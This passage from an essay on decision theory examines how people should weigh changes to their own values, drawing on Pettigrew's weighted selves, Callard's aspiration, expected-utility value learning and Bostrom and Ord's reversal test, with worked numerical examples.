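Pettigrew argues that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values, and use a weighted average of all their utilities. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote a book on the subject after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

Suppose a man who once wanted a large family now prefers his freedom. If he adopts a child, he will come to love being a parent. If he doesn't, he will be fairly content:

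| Self | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 4 |
| Present | 4 | 8 |
| Future, as the choice makes him | 9 | 7 |

If the past, present and future selves have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, parenthood is worth

0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.3,

and life without children is worth 6.9, so he shouldn't adopt. If he swaps the weights of his present and future selves, parenthood wins by 7.3 to 6.7. He can include uncertainty as well. With these second weights and a 20% chance that parenthood won't suit him, in which case his future self would score it 2, parenthood falls to 6.6 and he should again stay as he is.

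The method works only if all the selves' utilities are on the same scale, but each utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. If the future parent's 9 were an 18 on the other selves' scale, parenthood would be worth 9.0 under the first weights and would win easily. Strotz ran into the same difficulty when he compared a person to a family of brothers.

He also has to choose the weights. An agent that preserves its goals gives all the weight to its present self, while the hedonistic agent that rewrote its own utility function gave all the weight to its future selves. Pettigrew's method allows weights in between, which offers some protection against bad changes. Suppose a drug would make you delighted to spend your life staring at a wall. Your present self gives that life a utility of 1 and your drugged self gives it 10, while your present and undrugged future selves both give an ordinary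 life 8. If only these selves count, you should take the drug only if your future self has more than about 78% of the weight.

But the present self decides how much weight the other selves get. If it may use its own values to decide, a stubborn person can give their future selves no weight, and the method changes nothing. If it may not, we need some reason why a person's future values should matter to them now even if they don't care about those values.

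### Learning to care about something

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that L. A. Paul and others who write about big decisions pay too much attention to the moment of choice. People usually become parents, musicians or scholars gradually, by working at it, and along the way they begin to understand the value of what they are doing.

One of Callard's examples is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She may promise herself some chocolate if she stays awake until the end of a symphony. Her present wants can't fully explain why she is in the class, because she could get chocolate more easily elsewhere. She also can't fully explain what is good about symphonies, since that is what she is trying to learn. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that she knows is incomplete and expects to understand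 better later.

This describes a common experience that goal preservation leaves out. The student thinks her present tastes are missing something, and she doesn't see her future love of music as a rival to them. Gandhi also changes by small steps, but he doesn't suspect that murder has some value he has failed to appreciate.

People can also have this feeling about things that aren't valuable. Someone who joins a cult may feel they are sensing a great truth that they can't yet put into words, and may attend meetings for the free food until they think they understand it. Callard's account explains how a person can rationally seek new values, but the person still needs some way to tell whether what they sense is good.

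### Between stubbornness and having no resistance

A person who judged every change by their present values would have to refuse much of their education. Suppose a teenager cares mostly about football and expects a literature degree to make them care more about novels. Their present values give them no more reason to want this than the paperclip maker had for starting to care about thumbtacks. They could study accounting, which would change what they know but not their goals, or study literature to earn a better salary. But someone who had successfully protected their values from change since the age of six would still have the values they had then.

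Having no resistance to value change is also dangerous. Someone who accepted any change they would later approve of could end up with almost any values, since members of a cult usually approve of having joined. Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are ways of presenting options to influence people's choices. Nudges are often judged by whether people approve of them afterwards, but people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

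Expected utility theory can allow for some openness if people are unsure what they value. Suppose a woman has a job offer abroad, and thinks there is a 60% chance that adventure matters most to her and a 40% chance that her family does:

| Option | If adventure matters most | If family matters most | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Stay | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

As things stand, she should go. If she could first find out what matters most to her, her expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. She therefore has a good reason to seek experiences that would teach her about her values, just as an ideal agent has a reason to accept free information about anything else.

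A trial month abroad would help if her reaction depended on what she really valued. Suppose 90% of people who care most about adventure would enjoy the month, but only 20% of those who care most about family would. If she then goes if she enjoys it and stays if she doesn't, the trial raises her expected utility from 6 to 8.2. But if the company throws so many parties that 80% of family-minded people would enjoy the month too, the trial raises it only to about 6.3.

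The same reasoning can help people decide which influences to trust. If a course would leave nearly all its students with the same values, whatever they were like beforehand, then adopting those values is weak evidence that they suit any particular student. The evidence is stronger if the student met the best arguments on several sides and was free to leave.

But this works only if there is already a fact about what the woman values. If she has no settled preference between adventure and family, the month abroad may create one, and her 60% isn't the probability of any existing fact about her values. She would then need something like Pettigrew's weights or Callard's aspiration.

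A person may also want to discover new values for its own sake. According to Philosophy Break, Paul thinks people should approach transformative choices by asking whether they want to find out how their lives would unfold. An expected-utility maximiser can have this wish, just as it can have a second-order desire to want different things. If the man considering adoption valued the discovery at 3, his present self would score parenthood 7 instead of 4, which is still below the 8 for staying as he is. But discovery alone is a poor guide, because he would also discover something by becoming a vampire or a heroin addict.

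### Would you change it the other way?

People sometimes resist a change simply because they favour whatever they have now, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing human intelligence, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks increasing a trait would be bad, we should ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are in effect claiming that the present level is about the best one, and we can ask them why.

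Suppose a shy man has a sociability of 40 out of 100. He refuses a permanent treatment that would raise it to 50, because he wouldn't feel like himself, and he would also refuse one that lowered it to 30. His sociability is 40 because of his genes and his schooldays, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were the best level for him.

He may have good reasons to refuse. Perhaps he has chosen a quiet job and quiet friends that suit a 40. The change might also be unpleasant at first. If he would lose 10 units of utility while getting used to it and then gain 3 a year, he should refuse with three years to live, but not with thirty. He might also reasonably fear side effects.

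Bostrom and Ord add a second test that deals with many of these reasons. Suppose an illness is about to lower the man's sociability to 30, so he accepts the treatment to stay at 40. Some years later the illness clears up, and he will rise to 50 unless he takes a free and harmless preventive drug. Rising to 50 would involve the same adjustment and lead to the same life as the change he originally refused. If he wouldn't take the drug, his job, his friends and the unpleasant adjustment can't explain his original refusal. Either he feared the treatment itself or he was just attached to the status quo.

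The first test can wrongly suggest bias when a trait is itself something a person values. Judged by their present values, Buchak's cautious chooser would be worse off if a pill made them neutral about risk. They would also be worse off if they became more cautious, with r(p) = p³ instead of p², because they would then take a sure $20 over an even chance of $100, which they now value at $25. It is no coincidence that both changes look bad to them, because they judge both by their present attitude to risk.

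The second test works better in such cases. If the cautious chooser were about to become less cautious, they would take a free drug to stop it, and Gandhi would certainly take one if he were gradually becoming willing to murder. It would be interesting to ask people who refuse a drug that would make them kinder whether they would take another to stop themselves growing kinder with age. Many probably would not, and if so, it is hard to believe that they refused the first one to protect their values.
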